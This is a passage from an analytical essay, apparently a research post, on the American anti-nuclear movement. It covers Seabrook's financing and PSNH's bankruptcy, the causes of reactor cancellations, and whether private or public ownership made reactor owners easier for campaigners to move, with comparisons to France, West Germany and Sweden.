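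The company went back to private lenders. Estimates of the plant's cost kept rising, and in March 1984 the firm in charge of construction told PSNH that the two reactors would cost a total of $10.1 billion. PSNH publicly rejected the figure and said the total would not exceed $6.9 billion. In April it stopped all work on the first reactor. It had stopped work on the second the previous September.

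Work on the first reactor resumed less than three months after the 1984 halt, which the Clamshell Alliance describes as the point when the money ran out. The plant's owners announced in a statement, preserved by the NRC, that construction would restart on 2 July under a new organisation called New Hampshire Yankee.

PSNH asked the commission to let it borrow $425 million. The Seacoast Anti-Pollution League, which had fought the cooling tunnels, took the dispute to the state Supreme Court. In one opinion, *Appeal of Seacoast Anti-Pollution League* (1984), the court recorded that the commission had agreed to examine whether finishing the first reactor made economic sense. Another opinion of the same name refers to proposed interest rates above 20 per cent. A monopoly's customers usually cannot leave, but this opinion also records that two smaller electric companies that bought power wholesale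 from PSNH, and accounted for 11 per cent of its sales, had given notice that they would end their contracts in 1986.

PSNH sold the $425 million of bonds at 17 per cent interest, or about $72 million a year. In 1985 the commission authorised up to $525 million more, some of it in bonds on which the company could defer the interest. Opponents challenged that too, in *Appeal of Conservation Law Foundation of New England, Inc* (1986), but lost in the Supreme Court of New Hampshire by 3 votes to 2, as the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Plant in N.H. Gets OK* reported in January 1986. Lenders were still willing to finance PSNH, but at higher interest rates, which the company accepted.

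Opponents of Seabrook had wanted the CWIP ban partly to stop the plant, but by this time it may have made PSNH more determined to finish it. In an opinion for the state Supreme Court, Souter (1984) interpreted the law to mean that a utility could not charge customers for any plant that had never operated, including one it had abandoned. If PSNH gave up on the first reactor, it would have to absorb the whole loss. If it finished the reactor and obtained a licence, it could ask the commission to add the cost to its rate base.

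### Bankruptcy

Workers substantially finished the first reactor in October 1986, but Massachusetts was refusing to plan an evacuation and the NRC had not licensed the plant for full power. Each month of delay added about $50 million to the project's cost. PSNH's share was roughly $18 million a month, and the company still could not charge its customers for the reactor.

In August 1987 PSNH asked the commission for an emergency price rise of 15 per cent, worth about $71 million a year. The commission concluded that the company needed more money but that the CWIP ban prevented the increase. To raise the same sum without charging for Seabrook, the commission would have had to allow a return of 52 per cent on shareholders' money. It referred the question to the state Supreme Court.

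On 15 October PSNH skipped a $37 million interest payment on its 17 per cent bonds. In December Midlantic National Bank, the bondholders' trustee, demanded immediate repayment of the entire $425 million, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Seabrook's chief owner fights bankruptcy on many fronts*.

The court ruled against PSNH on 26 January 1988. The company argued that the constitution entitled it to prices that would keep it solvent. Batchelder answered that the constitution guaranteed only a fair balance between customers and investors, and that PSNH's investors had already received a higher return for taking the risk. He called the request a bailout and noted that utilities in states without such a ban had abandoned unfinished reactors, while PSNH had chosen to continue. PSNH had invested $214 million in the first reactor by the end of April 1979, a week before the ban took effect,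 and nearly $1.77 billion by the end of 1987. It therefore spent almost 88 per cent of the money after it knew that customers would not pay in advance.

PSNH filed for bankruptcy two days later, under a procedure that holds off creditors while a company reorganises. The Harvard Crimson's *Seabrook Plant Files for Bankruptcy* reported that PSNH was the first major investor-owned utility to do so since the Depression. Seabrook accounted for $2.1 billion of the company's $2.7 billion in assets.

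PSNH attributed its failure to the size of its investment, the delay in getting a licence, and the CWIP ban, according to the Supreme Court of New Hampshire's *Appeal of Richards* (1991). Opponents had helped to bring about the delay and the ban. PSNH had an interest in blaming the law and the regulators rather than its own managers, but the commission's findings support its basic complaint that it had a finished plant and no income from it.

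Northeast Utilities, the company that had planned the Montague reactors, bought PSNH for $2.3 billion. Under its agreement with the state, basic electricity prices rose by an average of 5.5 per cent a year for seven years, which compounds to about 45 per cent. Some shareholders appealed, saying the increases were too small, and so did the Campaign for Ratepayers Rights, which said they were too large. The court rejected both appeals. The commission thought its ordinary method would probably have produced higher prices, so the bankruptcy may have saved customers some money, although they still had to pay for Seabrook.

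The New Hampshire Electric Cooperative, which also owned part of the plant, belonged to its customers, so it had no outside shareholders to share the loss. *A Nightmare Named Seabrook*, a history from the national association of electric cooperatives (NRECA), lists it among three partners that the project bankrupted.

### Did the opponents win?

The second of the two planned reactors never opened. Opponents count this as a victory, and financial pressure was certainly important in stopping it. The reactor was less than a quarter finished at the end of 1982, and completing it would have taken a great deal more money. In August 1983 Connecticut's regulators ordered the two owners based there to stop paying for it, and PSNH suspended work the next month. Owners with 59 per cent of the project voted to cancel the reactor in 1984, but PSNH vetoed the decision. The owners eventually scrapped the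 reactor.

The first reactor was about two-thirds complete at the end of 1982, so its owners had less to gain by stopping. Once it was finished, bankruptcy changed who owned PSNH but gave nobody a good reason to dismantle a plant that could sell electricity. The reactor entered commercial service in August 1990, after the project had cost $6.2 billion, according to WVCB's *25 years later, Seabrook remains pivotal in nuclear debate*. It was still running in April 2026, when the governors of all six New England states called for continued support for the region's nuclear plants (Nuclear News, *New England governors announce joint support for nuclear energy*, 2026). New Hampshire's government now wants more nuclear plants, according to Rains (2026), in *Why nuclear, why New Hampshire, why now?*.

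Some participants have claimed more than this. Politics Outdoors' *Took it to Wall Street* (2011), a recollection by one of the New York protesters, wrongly credits the movement with preventing any American reactor from getting a licence after 1979. The NRC licensed Diablo Canyon, Shoreham and Seabrook itself after that date.

Bupp gives managers and regulators the main responsibility for PSNH's collapse. Three years of official indecision over the cooling tunnels allowed costs to rise, and the dispute over CWIP weakened the company's finances. But Bupp argues that PSNH could still have written off the project in 1980 and survived, though shareholders might have gone without dividends for a while. Its managers instead bet the company on finishing the plant close to the latest budget, although every previous budget had been too low. According to Publishers Weekly, Henry Bedford's history of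 the plant, *Seabrook Station*, also stresses mismanagement. Bedford thought citizens' groups had failed to stop the licence because they lacked money, scientific expertise and political power.

Bupp warned that PSNH might fail, and did so before the bankruptcy, so the warning did not rely on hindsight. But Bupp says little about who created the obstacles. The Seacoast Anti-Pollution League had kept the tunnels in dispute, and customers' anger had put CWIP on the ballot. The Clamshell Alliance, by contrast, describes the votes that deprived PSNH of money but leaves out the managers' decision to keep building without it. At Shoreham, too, opponents faced a company whose managers had made costly mistakes, according to its regulators.

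The best-supported explanation combines the two. Opponents helped take away PSNH's cheapest sources of money, and its managers replaced them with more expensive ones until the company could no longer pay. More cautious managers under the same pressure might have cancelled both reactors around 1980, giving the opponents what they wanted and leaving PSNH solvent.

Ed Brown, who led the effort to finish Seabrook, later acknowledged that the protests had made companies consider whether a new plant was worth the cost.

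## What stopped the reactors: protest, accidents, costs or falling demand

American utilities and government agencies ordered 259 commercial reactors between 1953 and 1978. Owners cancelled 124 of them, according to the US Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003*. Another 132 received full-power licences, and work on the other three stopped indefinitely. Seabrook and Shoreham accounted for only three of the 259 orders, so what campaigners achieved at those two sites is weak evidence of why owners cancelled nearly half of the total.

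### What it means to stop a reactor

People who say a campaign stopped a reactor may mean that the utility never ordered it, cancelled it, finished it late, paid more for it, or finished it but never used it. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

Cancellations are the easiest to count. The Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983) counted a reactor as cancelled only if its owner had ordered the steam supply system, which includes the reactor itself, and later decided not to finish the plant. A utility could announce a plant for free and apply for a construction permit for $125,000, but once it placed an order, it had to pay charges if it cancelled. Crediting a campaign with a cancellation requires showing that the owner would otherwise still have wanted the plant.

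A campaign caused a delay if it held up a plant that would otherwise have moved ahead. The extra cost is the interest for that period plus the cost of any design changes that opponents forced. If a company has finished a reactor but cannot use it, as at Shoreham, a lack of money to build cannot be the reason. The effect of opposition is hardest to judge for reactors that nobody ordered, because they leave no permit application or cancellation notice. A researcher can only compare places and periods with more and less opposition, or look for a utility's private records.

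One outcome can also lead to another. For example, a lawsuit can delay a plant, which adds interest costs, and the owner then cancels it for lack of money. The owner can truthfully blame its finances, even though the opponents' lawsuit contributed to the cancellation.

### Orders and cancellations by year

| Year | Reactors ordered | Reactors cancelled | Total cancelled so far |
|---|---|---|---|
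| 1953–1971 | 138 | 0 | 0 |
| 1972 | 38 | 7 | 7 |
| 1973 | 42 | 0 | 7 |
| 1974 | 28 | 9 | 16 |
| 1975 | 4 | 13 | 29 |
| 1976 | 3 | 1 | 30 |
| 1977 | 4 | 10 | 40 |
| 1978 | 2 | 13 | 53 |
| 1979 | 0 | 6 | 59 |
| 1980 | 0 | 15 | 74 |
| 1981 | 0 | 9 | 83 |
| 1982 | 0 | 18 | 101 |
| 1983–1995 | 0 | 23 | 124 |

These figures come from the Energy Information Administration's 2003 review. Its 1983 study gives slightly different numbers for some years.

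By the end of 1976, a few months before the mass arrests at Seabrook, owners had cancelled 30 reactors, about a quarter of the eventual total. By the end of 1978, three months before the Three Mile Island accident, they had cancelled 53, or 43 per cent. None of these early cancellations involved a plant under construction, and in about half of them the owner had not applied for a construction permit, so opponents had no building site to occupy and often no licensing hearing to contest.

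Orders collapsed even earlier, but not immediately after what was probably the opponents' most important victory in court. The *Calvert Cliffs* ruling of July 1971 forced the regulator to weigh each plant's environmental harm, which slowed licensing for a while. The regulator issued four construction permits in 1971, compared with ten the year before. But utilities still ordered 80 reactors in 1972 and 1973.

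In the second half of 1974, utilities postponed about half of all their nuclear projects, according to a government report quoted in the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*. The postponements came before the anti-nuclear Clamshell Alliance was founded, and the report attributed them to worsening finances and lower forecasts of demand.

Cancellations after 1978 are harder to explain from their dates alone. A utility that cancelled a reactor in 1980 may have lost interest in it in 1975 and waited to see whether demand recovered.

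### The demand that never came

A utility needs enough power stations to meet its peak load, the highest demand it expects at any moment. Between 1966 and 1972, regional forecasts of peak load growth were generally about 7 per cent a year or more, enough to double the load in ten years. The Arab oil embargo of 1973 made fuel and electricity more expensive and helped cause a recession. Customers used less electricity than the companies had expected.

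The forecasts fell almost every year after that. In 1972, utilities in the north-eastern region, which included New York and New England, expected growth of 7.7 per cent a year. In 1978 they expected 3.4 per cent, and in 1981 they expected 1.8 per cent.

If such a region had a peak load of 10,000 megawatts, it would need about 11,000 megawatts more after ten years of growth at 7.7 per cent a year, or nine or ten large reactors. At 3.4 per cent it would need about 4,000 megawatts more, and at 1.8 per cent about 2,000, which two reactors could supply. These figures leave out spare capacity and the replacement of old plants. A company that had ordered reactors based on the 1972 forecast would have found most of them unnecessary before it started building.

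Lower demand did not make every reactor useless, though. An owner could postpone a plant instead of cancelling it, and a new reactor could save money by replacing power stations that burned expensive oil. According to the Energy Information Administration's 1983 study, this was still true in the north-east. Slower growth therefore explains the cancellation of a reactor at the planning stage better than it explains the fate of a nearly finished one like Shoreham.

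### The rising cost of money

Utilities also had to borrow more, at higher rates. Private electric companies raised 30 per cent of their capital from outside investors in 1965 and 53 per cent in 1980. Over the same period, the average yield on new A-rated utility bonds rose from 4.7 to 13.4 per cent.

If a company borrows $250 million at the end of each of eight years to build a plant, interest at 4.7 per cent adds about $360 million to the $2 billion cost. At 13.4 per cent, it adds about $1.24 billion. The higher rate makes the plant almost 40 per cent more expensive, even without protests or tighter safety rules.

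High interest rates also reversed the incentive to build that the economists Averch and Johnson had described in 1962. In 1965 utilities earned 12.6 per cent on their shareholders' money, far more than they paid to borrow, and investors valued their shares at 2.3 times their recorded assets. By 1980 they earned 11.5 per cent, less than the yield on new utility bonds, and their shares were worth only 0.7 times recorded assets. Selling new shares at that price to pay for a reactor hurt existing shareholders, so managers had good reason to build less.

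Cancelling a plant could even improve a company's cash flow. A reactor under construction usually brought in nothing, but a company that abandoned one could usually recover its costs from customers, typically over ten years. Tax deductions covered part of the rest. The study estimated that investors would bear between a quarter and a third of the cost in a typical case. New Hampshire's law barred PSNH from recovering an abandoned plant's costs from customers.

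Campaigners contributed to the financial squeeze. According to the study, consumer activism put pressure on state commissions to hold down electricity prices, which left companies with less cash. But customers' groups did not cause the inflation or the interest rates that made those prices inadequate.

### The reasons owners gave

The Energy Information Administration listed 100 reactor cancellations up to the end of 1982. It took the owners' reasons from commission rulings for the largest losses and asked the utilities about the rest. Owners cited lower demand forecasts for 52 reactors, lack of finance for 44 and regulation for 38. In 18 cases another source of electricity had become cheaper, and in six a state had refused a certificate. Most owners gave more than one reason, and none blamed regulation alone.

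GAO's *Electric Powerplant Cancellations and Delays* (1980), a review by Congress's auditors, covered power stations of every kind. It also put slower growth in demand first among the main reasons for cancellations and delays, and financing second. Its five main reasons included doubts about the acceptability and future of nuclear power.

The 1983 study had no category for opposition, but its notes mention it at several plants. Local people fought the Bell station in New York because they feared it would warm Cayuga Lake. Environmentalists disputed the use of the Hudson River to cool two reactors at Verplanck. At Bailly in Indiana, the construction permit ran out during a delay that consumer groups had helped to prolong. The study also links four Californian reactors to the 1976 state law on nuclear waste. Together, these cases account for eight of the 100 reactors.

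The true number could be higher or lower than eight. San Diego Gas & Electric lobbied hard for an exemption from the Californian law (Benson 2019, *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants*), so it evidently still wanted its two reactors. But Benson doubts that California would have built many more reactors without the law, given what was happening elsewhere.

Opposition may also have contributed to some outcomes that were attributed to other causes. For the reactors at Montague, where Sam Lovejoy had toppled the weather tower, the study lists lower demand and lack of finance among the reasons. Both are consistent with the claim that a local campaign against higher electricity prices helped to defeat the plant. In Wisconsin, two of the three state commissioners rejected the Tyrone reactor because they thought demand was too low, but in the same opinion they ordered a study of a coal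 plant about the size of the main owner's share. Critics took that order as a sign of bias against nuclear power.

Falling demand and high borrowing costs also affected coal, oil and gas plants, yet utilities cancelled only 39 of those over the same period, with about a fifth of the capacity of the cancelled reactors. According to the study, the difference arose because reactors took longer to build and had higher and less predictable costs. Opponents might have contributed to both problems.

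### Why reactors became so expensive

Nuclear construction costs were climbing steeply before Three Mile Island. They rose by an average of nearly 18 per cent a year over the 1970s, before adjusting for inflation, according to *Construction Cost Overruns* (1980), a study by NRRI, the state regulators' research institute. Shoreham's estimated cost was rising while Suffolk County still supported LILCO, the company building the plant. The magazine RAIN (1977) reported that LILCO was about to raise its estimate by 20 per cent, from $969 million to about $1.16 billion, and delay completion from 1979 to 1980.

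In *Power Plant Cost Escalation* (1981), Charles Komanoff, an energy analyst and opponent of nuclear power, compared 46 reactors completed between 1971 and 1978 with 116 coal plants of about the same age. He measured how costs had changed, tried to trace the changes to engineering and regulation, and concluded that coal had become cheaper than nuclear. AEI's *Can America Build Nuclear Again* reports his count of federal guides on how to design and build a reactor, which rose from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978, well before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

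The accident made this worse for plants then under construction. AEI, a conservative research institute, cites a 2016 study by Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus in which the median such plant took 2.2 times as long to build and cost 2.8 times as much, excluding interest, as reactors finished earlier. Not all of the increase was due to the accident, because the later reactors were also under construction during years when owners postponed projects for lack of money or customers. Regulators did not necessarily cause the delays.

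Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) give the most detailed cost breakdown in *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*. Across 107 American reactors, they found that costs more than doubled each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled. For three of the four most common designs, the first plant was the cheapest, so utilities did not save money by repeating them.

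They then divided the cost of one standard design into 61 items and compared estimates from 1976 and 1987. Indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, accounted for 72 per cent of the increase. The compilers of the government database behind these estimates had blamed new safety rules, but also repeated redesign, rework and low morale. In a survey at six plants, workers attributed 27 per cent of their unproductive time to missing materials and tools, which is mainly a management failure.

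Eash-Gates and colleagues attributed about 30 per cent of the increase in the cost of the containment building, the steel and concrete shell around the reactor, directly to safety inspections and similar interference with the work. This figure does not measure regulation's share of the cost increases that campaigners saw. The estimate covers 1976 to 2017, and about 80 per cent of the increase came after 1987, when the movement's main battles were nearly over. The building's direct costs were also only 3 or 4 per cent of a plant's total cost in 1976 and 1987. Regulation may have raised other costs indirectly, for example by prompting redesigns.

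These studies show that regulation mattered, but not how much of it the opponents caused. Some of the new rules followed from *Calvert Cliffs*, a case that a citizens' committee brought. Others dealt with safety problems that emerged only as larger reactors went into service, and the regulator would have had to address those anyway.

### Measuring opposition

Cohen's 1979 study of licensing cases comes closest to measuring what opponents did. It found that certain interventions raised a plant's cost by up to 10 per cent, but it covers only hearings. Benson tried to capture the wider political climate by studying American coal and nuclear plants begun in the 1960s and 1970s.

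His measures included how liberal a state's policies were, how many environmental groups it had, and how many people thought the government spent too little on the environment. He tested whether these predicted construction cost and time, after allowing for such things as the plant's size, design and starting date. The measures were correlated with both cost and time for nuclear plants, but not for coal plants. The coal comparison is useful because a state where all construction was slow and expensive should have had slow, expensive coal plants too.

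The study still does not show what a protest or lawsuit cost. A liberal state may have had stricter officials whether or not anyone campaigned, and Benson had no direct measure of local opposition. The American coal plants he studied were all finished before 1978, so his data on them do not cover the years after Three Mile Island. He calls his findings suggestive and asks for better data on opposition.

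### Public opinion and the accident

In July 1977, two months after the mass arrests at Seabrook, 69 per cent of Americans approved of building more nuclear plants, according to a CBS News and New York Times poll. In April 1979, just after the Three Mile Island accident, 46 per cent did. By 1986, after Chernobyl, support had fallen to 34 per cent.

Public hostility therefore cannot explain why orders fell from 28 in 1974 to four in 1975, when most people probably still wanted more reactors. The polls also don't show how much of the later fall in support was due to the accident. The movement had almost two years between the first two polls to persuade people, but a 23-point drop in that time looks more like the effect of a frightening event than of steady campaigning.

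General support for nuclear power was also a poor guide to local support for a particular plant. Seabrook voters rejected the plant there in 1976, even though a large majority of the country supported nuclear power.

### Who gets the credit

The boldest account comes from the writer Mark Lynas, who said that the Three Mile Island accident and "the birth of an anti-nuclear movement" had stopped dozens of reactors. Koomey, an energy researcher, quotes him in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause* and considers this too simple. *Was Three Mile Island the main driver of US nuclear power's decline?* (2013) introduces an article Koomey wrote with Nate Hultman. He answers with a flat no because the industry was already in serious trouble, and the figures for reactor orders support him.

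Komanoff gave a broader explanation in a 1991 article on the "blows" that had stopped nuclear power. Komanoff (2026), in *Nuclear Power*, says the article blamed grassroots opposition, extraordinary bad luck and the industry's weaknesses. He has since changed sides and now wants more reactors, but he has not withdrawn the economic findings of his 1981 book. His more recent research puts much of the blame for the high cost of the Vogtle plant in Georgia on its managers.

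A more modest claim is that the movement made the accident matter politically. Three Mile Island led to a ten-month pause in operating licences and to the rule on evacuation planning. The rule gave opponents a new means of obstruction, but they needed a government willing to use it. Because Suffolk County had become hostile to LILCO, the rule became an obstacle there for years. Elsewhere it usually did not. Between 1980 and 1990 the NRC granted 49 full-power licences, and the number of reactors allowed to operate rose from 69 to 112.

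Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, argues in the group's *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) that activists failed to defeat nuclear power in national politics. Instead, he argues, increasingly strict rules from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) made new plants too expensive. He is unsure why the rules tightened. The NRC may have had no incentive to get reactors built, or activists may have set out to slow the industry through regulation. He writes that deciding between these explanations would require knowing the motives of the people at the NRC.

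Some campaigners certainly meant to make reactors more expensive. The Clamshell Alliance described money as the industry's weak point and acted accordingly. But campaigners' intentions do not show that they brought about the NRC's rules, and Heninger's two possibilities leave out the safety problems that reactors had had.

Timing is a bigger problem for Heninger's account. In AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, he writes that the NRC tightened its rules until new plants became uneconomic. But the NRC took over licensing in 1975, when the industry had already placed all but 13 of its 259 orders. Its rules could have raised the cost of plants already under way and discouraged companies from ordering again, but they came too late to cause the collapse of 1974 and 1975. The rules of its predecessor may have contributed to that collapse.

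### Seabrook, Shoreham and the country

The evidence that county and state opposition stopped a reactor is strongest for Shoreham. LILCO had finished and paid for the reactor, so neither slow growth in demand nor construction costs explain why it never sold electricity. It was the only one of the 49 reactors licensed for full power between 1980 and 1990 that never entered commercial service. It would very probably have opened in the mid-1980s without the county's refusal and the state's threats, unless LILCO had gone bankrupt first.

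At Seabrook, opponents contributed to delays, higher costs and the bankruptcy of PSNH, but the first reactor still opened. It is less clear whether they stopped the second. In 1983 the Energy Information Administration named 13 reactors as the most likely to be cancelled, mainly because their owners had built so little of them. The list included Seabrook's second reactor, which was 15 per cent complete. Owners cancelled 11 of the 13, and only Vogtle 2 and South Texas 2 opened. Seabrook's second reactor would therefore probably have been cancelled even without the Clamshell Alliance, although the ban on charging customers in advance made it harder to finance.

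Nationally, slower growth in demand and the rising cost of capital are enough to explain most of the fall in reactor orders. Opponents contributed more to some individual cancellations and to the general rise in costs, but nobody has reliably estimated their share.

The campaigns may have had more influence on what happened next. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment judged that by 1984 no electric utility would seriously consider nuclear power. At the end of the 1980s the General Accounting Office gave both increased costs and strong public opposition as reasons against ordering a new plant. After Shoreham, a utility had to consider the risk that it would finish a reactor and never run it, as well as the risk of cost overruns. Since no utility placed an order, we can't tell which risk deterred them more.

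## Whether private ownership made the utilities easier to move

Campaigners at Seabrook and Shoreham faced private companies, as opponents of AI development do. This similarity supports the precedent only if private ownership affected the outcome. If it made the utilities easier to move, campaigners would find it easier to stop a half-built reactor owned by shareholders than one owned by a government in the same political system, with the same need for loans and permits. Some private utilities did give way, but this doesn't prove that ownership mattered, because a public agency in the same position might have given way too.

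No two reactors differed only in whether their owner was public or private. But American public agencies also built reactors, under the same federal licensing rules as private companies, and state monopolies built them in other countries.

### The cost of holding out and the cost of giving in

Research on the American civil rights movement offers a way to compare different kinds of owner. *Local Struggles* (Luders 2010) explains the decisions of businesses and officials in terms of two costs. Disruption costs are the losses a movement causes, directly or indirectly, while its target holds out. Concession costs are what the target loses, or expects to lose, by giving the movement what it wants.

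According to Turner and De Fazio's *Vacillators or Resisters?*, the theory predicts that a target will give in when disruption would cost it a lot and concession would cost it little, and resist when the reverse is true. When both costs are high, it wavers between token concessions, negotiation and repression, and when both are low, it follows local custom.

A utility that has borrowed $1 billion at 12 per cent for a half-built reactor pays $120 million in interest for each year of delay. If it abandons the plant, the state commission may let it recover the $1 billion from customers in ten equal yearly payments, without a return. Discounted at 12 per cent, those payments are worth about $565 million today, so the company loses about $435 million, or more than three and a half years' interest. If the law forbids any recovery, as New Hampshire's did, the company loses the whole $1 billion,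 or more than eight years' interest.

A lawsuit that delays this plant for a year therefore costs the company money, but abandoning the plant would cost it more. Opponents can change that by prolonging the delay, or someone can reduce what the company would lose by conceding. At Shoreham, the county prolonged the delay, and the state then offered LILCO price rises in return for closing the plant.

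The same arithmetic would apply to a public agency, which has no shareholders. If it had borrowed $1 billion at the same rate, it would owe the same interest. Giving up might even be cheaper for the agency, because many public agencies set their own prices and can charge customers for an abandoned reactor without asking a commission. Its directors would have to worry about voters or the politicians who appointed them. Luders meant the theory to cover political actors as well as businesses.

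Turner and De Fazio tested the theory on a government, the Unionist cabinet that ran Northern Ireland in 1968. That October, police attacked civil rights marchers in Derry in front of television cameras, and the British government pressed the cabinet for reform. In November the prime minister, Terence O'Neill, announced a package that addressed housing but did not give everyone a vote in local elections. This looks like the wavering the theory predicts, but William Craig, the minister in charge of the police, kept resisting and lost his post for it. Turner and De Fazio conclude that a theory of costs must also account for ideology and emotion.

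Company managers can be stubborn too, as PSNH's were in refusing to write off Seabrook.

King (2011) gives a reason to expect companies to be easier targets than states. He argues that disruption should be especially important against companies because a few senior managers make the decisions and outsiders have little other way to make them listen, whereas more people can influence a state's decisions. Utilities were more open to outsiders than most companies, since opponents could question their witnesses in licensing and price hearings. A few people can also control a public agency. Three directors ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal agency that became one of the country's largest reactor builders.

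### What protests did to share prices

A private company does have one weakness that a public agency lacks, because its owners can sell their shares. In 2007 the sociologists Brayden King and Sarah Soule published a study of whether protests made investors sell. They took every protest that *The New York Times* had reported between 1962 and 1990 against a publicly traded American company whose share prices they had. When a company faced several protests in a month, they counted only the first. This left 342 protests, including 38 about nuclear weapons or nuclear safety.

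For each company, King and Soule used the previous 239 days of trading to estimate how its shares usually moved with the market. They compared the actual return with the expected one on each day from 20 days before the protest to five days after it, and added up the differences. They started before the protest because investors often hear about one in advance. On average, the shares did 1.03 per cent worse than expected over the 26 days, a shortfall about 70 per cent as large as the effect of a corporate acquisition.

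Because companies also make news for other reasons, King and Soule removed cases in which something else important had happened, such as a lawsuit or an earnings announcement. This left 274 protests and reduced the average fall to 0.40 per cent. The test statistic was 1.90, just below the usual 1.96 threshold for significance, although King and Soule marked the result as significant. Over a shorter window of 11 days, the fall was 0.24 per cent and met the threshold. Protests probably lowered share prices slightly.

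In a further analysis of 255 cases, returns were about 5.6 percentage points lower when a protest concerned consumers and 4.1 points lower when it concerned workers, after allowing for other differences. Each extra paragraph of newspaper coverage was associated with a further drop of 0.1 points. Crowd size, the number of groups behind the protest and whether there was a boycott made no clear difference. Returns fell less for companies that had already received a lot of press coverage, perhaps because investors already knew about their problems.

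The result for consumer protests fits what happened in New Hampshire, where the campaign over electricity bills did PSNH more financial harm than the occupations did. Similarly, southern businesses tended to desegregate where supporters of the civil rights movement had economic leverage, white opposition was weak and local politics were favourable.

King and Soule use Shoreham as an example of protest undermining investors' confidence. They say the protests changed how people saw the plant, and costs then rose until LILCO abandoned it. They leave out the county's refusal to plan an evacuation and the state's control of electricity prices, and they attribute the cost increases to protest even though costs had begun rising before the mass protests.

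LILCO's shareholders had a stake worth less than $4 billion in early 1989, so an average fall of 1.03 per cent would have cost them at most about $41 million. That is far less than the $1.4 billion the state commission had made them absorb.

The study did not follow what the companies did after their share prices fell, so it cannot show whether they made concessions. It also could not compare private utilities with publicly owned ones, which have no shares to trade. It shows that protest can affect a company's owners, but not whether those owners are easier to influence than a government.

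### Public agencies that gave up reactors

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) supplied electricity across Tennessee and parts of neighbouring states. It had no shareholders, and no state commission set its prices. It planned 17 reactors, more than most private utilities could consider, and cancelled eight of them between 1982 and 1984, after spending billions of dollars. Like many private companies, it had overestimated how much electricity people would use, and it recovered the cost from its customers.

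TVA's retreat is poor evidence that campaigners could move a public owner, because lower demand explains most of it. But it shows that public owners abandoned reactors for much the same reasons as private ones. The number of reactors that private companies cancelled is therefore little help in judging whether their shareholders made them give way.

Washington State provides a closer parallel to PSNH's bankruptcy. The Washington Public Power Supply System, a consortium of public utilities, set out to build five reactors at once. Its total cost estimate rose from about $4 billion to nearly $24 billion. In November 1981 the state's voters approved a measure requiring a public vote before the consortium could borrow more for large power projects. A federal court later blocked the measure because it would have interfered with contracts that protected existing bondholders.

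By then the consortium could no longer raise enough money for the fourth and fifth reactors, and it cancelled them in January 1982. Eighty-eight local utilities had promised to pay for the two reactors whether or not they ever produced electricity. Groups of angry customers urged the utilities not to pay. In June 1983 the state's highest court ruled that the Washington utilities had lacked the legal authority to make this promise. In July the consortium defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds, then the largest default by an American public body.

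The consortium did not default on its bonds for the other three reactors, although it stopped building two of them. The Bonneville Power Administration, a federal agency that sells electricity from dams in the region, guaranteed most of that debt. The same public body was dangerously exposed to its lenders on the two reactors without Bonneville's guarantee, and much less exposed on the other three.

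Voters had more direct control over the Sacramento Municipal Utility District, a publicly owned utility whose board they elected. Its only reactor, Rancho Seco, opened in 1975 but broke down often, and an accident in December 1985 kept it shut for more than two years. In June 1988 voters narrowly rejected a proposal to close it and gave it a trial period. A year later they voted by about 53 to 47 per cent to stop running it, and the utility shut it down the next day.

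The reactor's poor record and high costs probably persuaded people who did not fear an accident, but opponents still closed a working, licensed reactor by winning a single local vote. The Massachusetts campaigns against buying more of the Seabrook plant had relied on the same kind of local control. The town of Seabrook also voted against the reactors, but it could not stop them because it did not own them. Pacific Gas & Electric's customers had no vote on running Diablo Canyon.

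Public ownership made some reactors easier to stop when the owners were local voters. The Tennessee Valley Authority was also publicly owned, but people in the region had much less control over it because the president appointed its directors and the Senate confirmed them.

### France and three other countries

France was the clearest case of a public owner that campaigners could not move. Électricité de France, a state monopoly, had run almost the whole electricity system since 1946. After the 1973 oil crisis, the government decided to get most of the country's electricity from reactors. AI Impacts notes that it announced the plan without a debate in parliament. In July 1977, tens of thousands of people marched on a reactor site at Creys-Malville and one protester died in the clash with police, but construction continued.

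French opponents of nuclear power won at Plogoff, in Brittany, where local resistance was persistent and the Socialist government elected in 1981 cancelled the planned reactors. But according to Kolb's *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements*, the government reduced the national programme only slightly, and did so because it expected a surplus of electricity. It also let communities hold referendums on nuclear projects, but regional bodies could overrule the results, and the government and the utility threatened uncooperative regions with economic hardship.

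Ownership is one possible explanation for the contrast with the United States. Kitschelt (1986), in *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest*, offers another, based on the political systems of four countries. He asked how open each system was to new demands, for example through its legislature, its parties and its dealings with interest groups, and how well the state could carry out the policies it adopted. A centralised government could carry out policy more easily if it had control over the economy and faced little interference from the courts.

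The table combines his classification with average delays for plants originally due to open between 1976 and 1980.

| Country | Openness to new demands | Capacity to carry out policy | Average delay by the early 1980s | Average delay by 1984 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Open | Weak | 73.7 months | 86 months |
| West Germany | Closed | Weak | 42.2 months | 56 months |
| Sweden | Open | Strong | 17.2 months | 26 months |
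| France | Closed | Strong | 15.9 months | 16 months |

Delays were long where the state was too weak to carry out its nuclear policy, whether or not the political system was open to opponents. American opponents could fight a reactor in Congress, in the states and at licensing hearings, and no single authority could get it past all three. West Germany's main parties supported nuclear power, but opponents could obstruct it through the courts and the federal system. But Kitschelt found no case in either country in which an appeals court had permanently revoked a reactor's licence.

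Openness mattered more for changing policy. In Sweden, the dispute entered party politics and led to a referendum in 1980. Parliament then decided to finish the reactors under construction but close all reactors by 2010. Short delays there did not mean that opponents had failed. Resources' *The Nuclear Power Controversy in Western Europe* also describes Sweden as one of the few countries where the debate stayed within ordinary politics. In France, opponents could neither influence the decision nor effectively obstruct it.

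Kitschelt also considered whether governments protected nuclear power more where energy companies were weak. That would fit France, which lacked strong energy companies, and the United States, which had them, but not West Germany or Sweden, which retreated from their long-term nuclear plans even though their energy industries were fairly weak.

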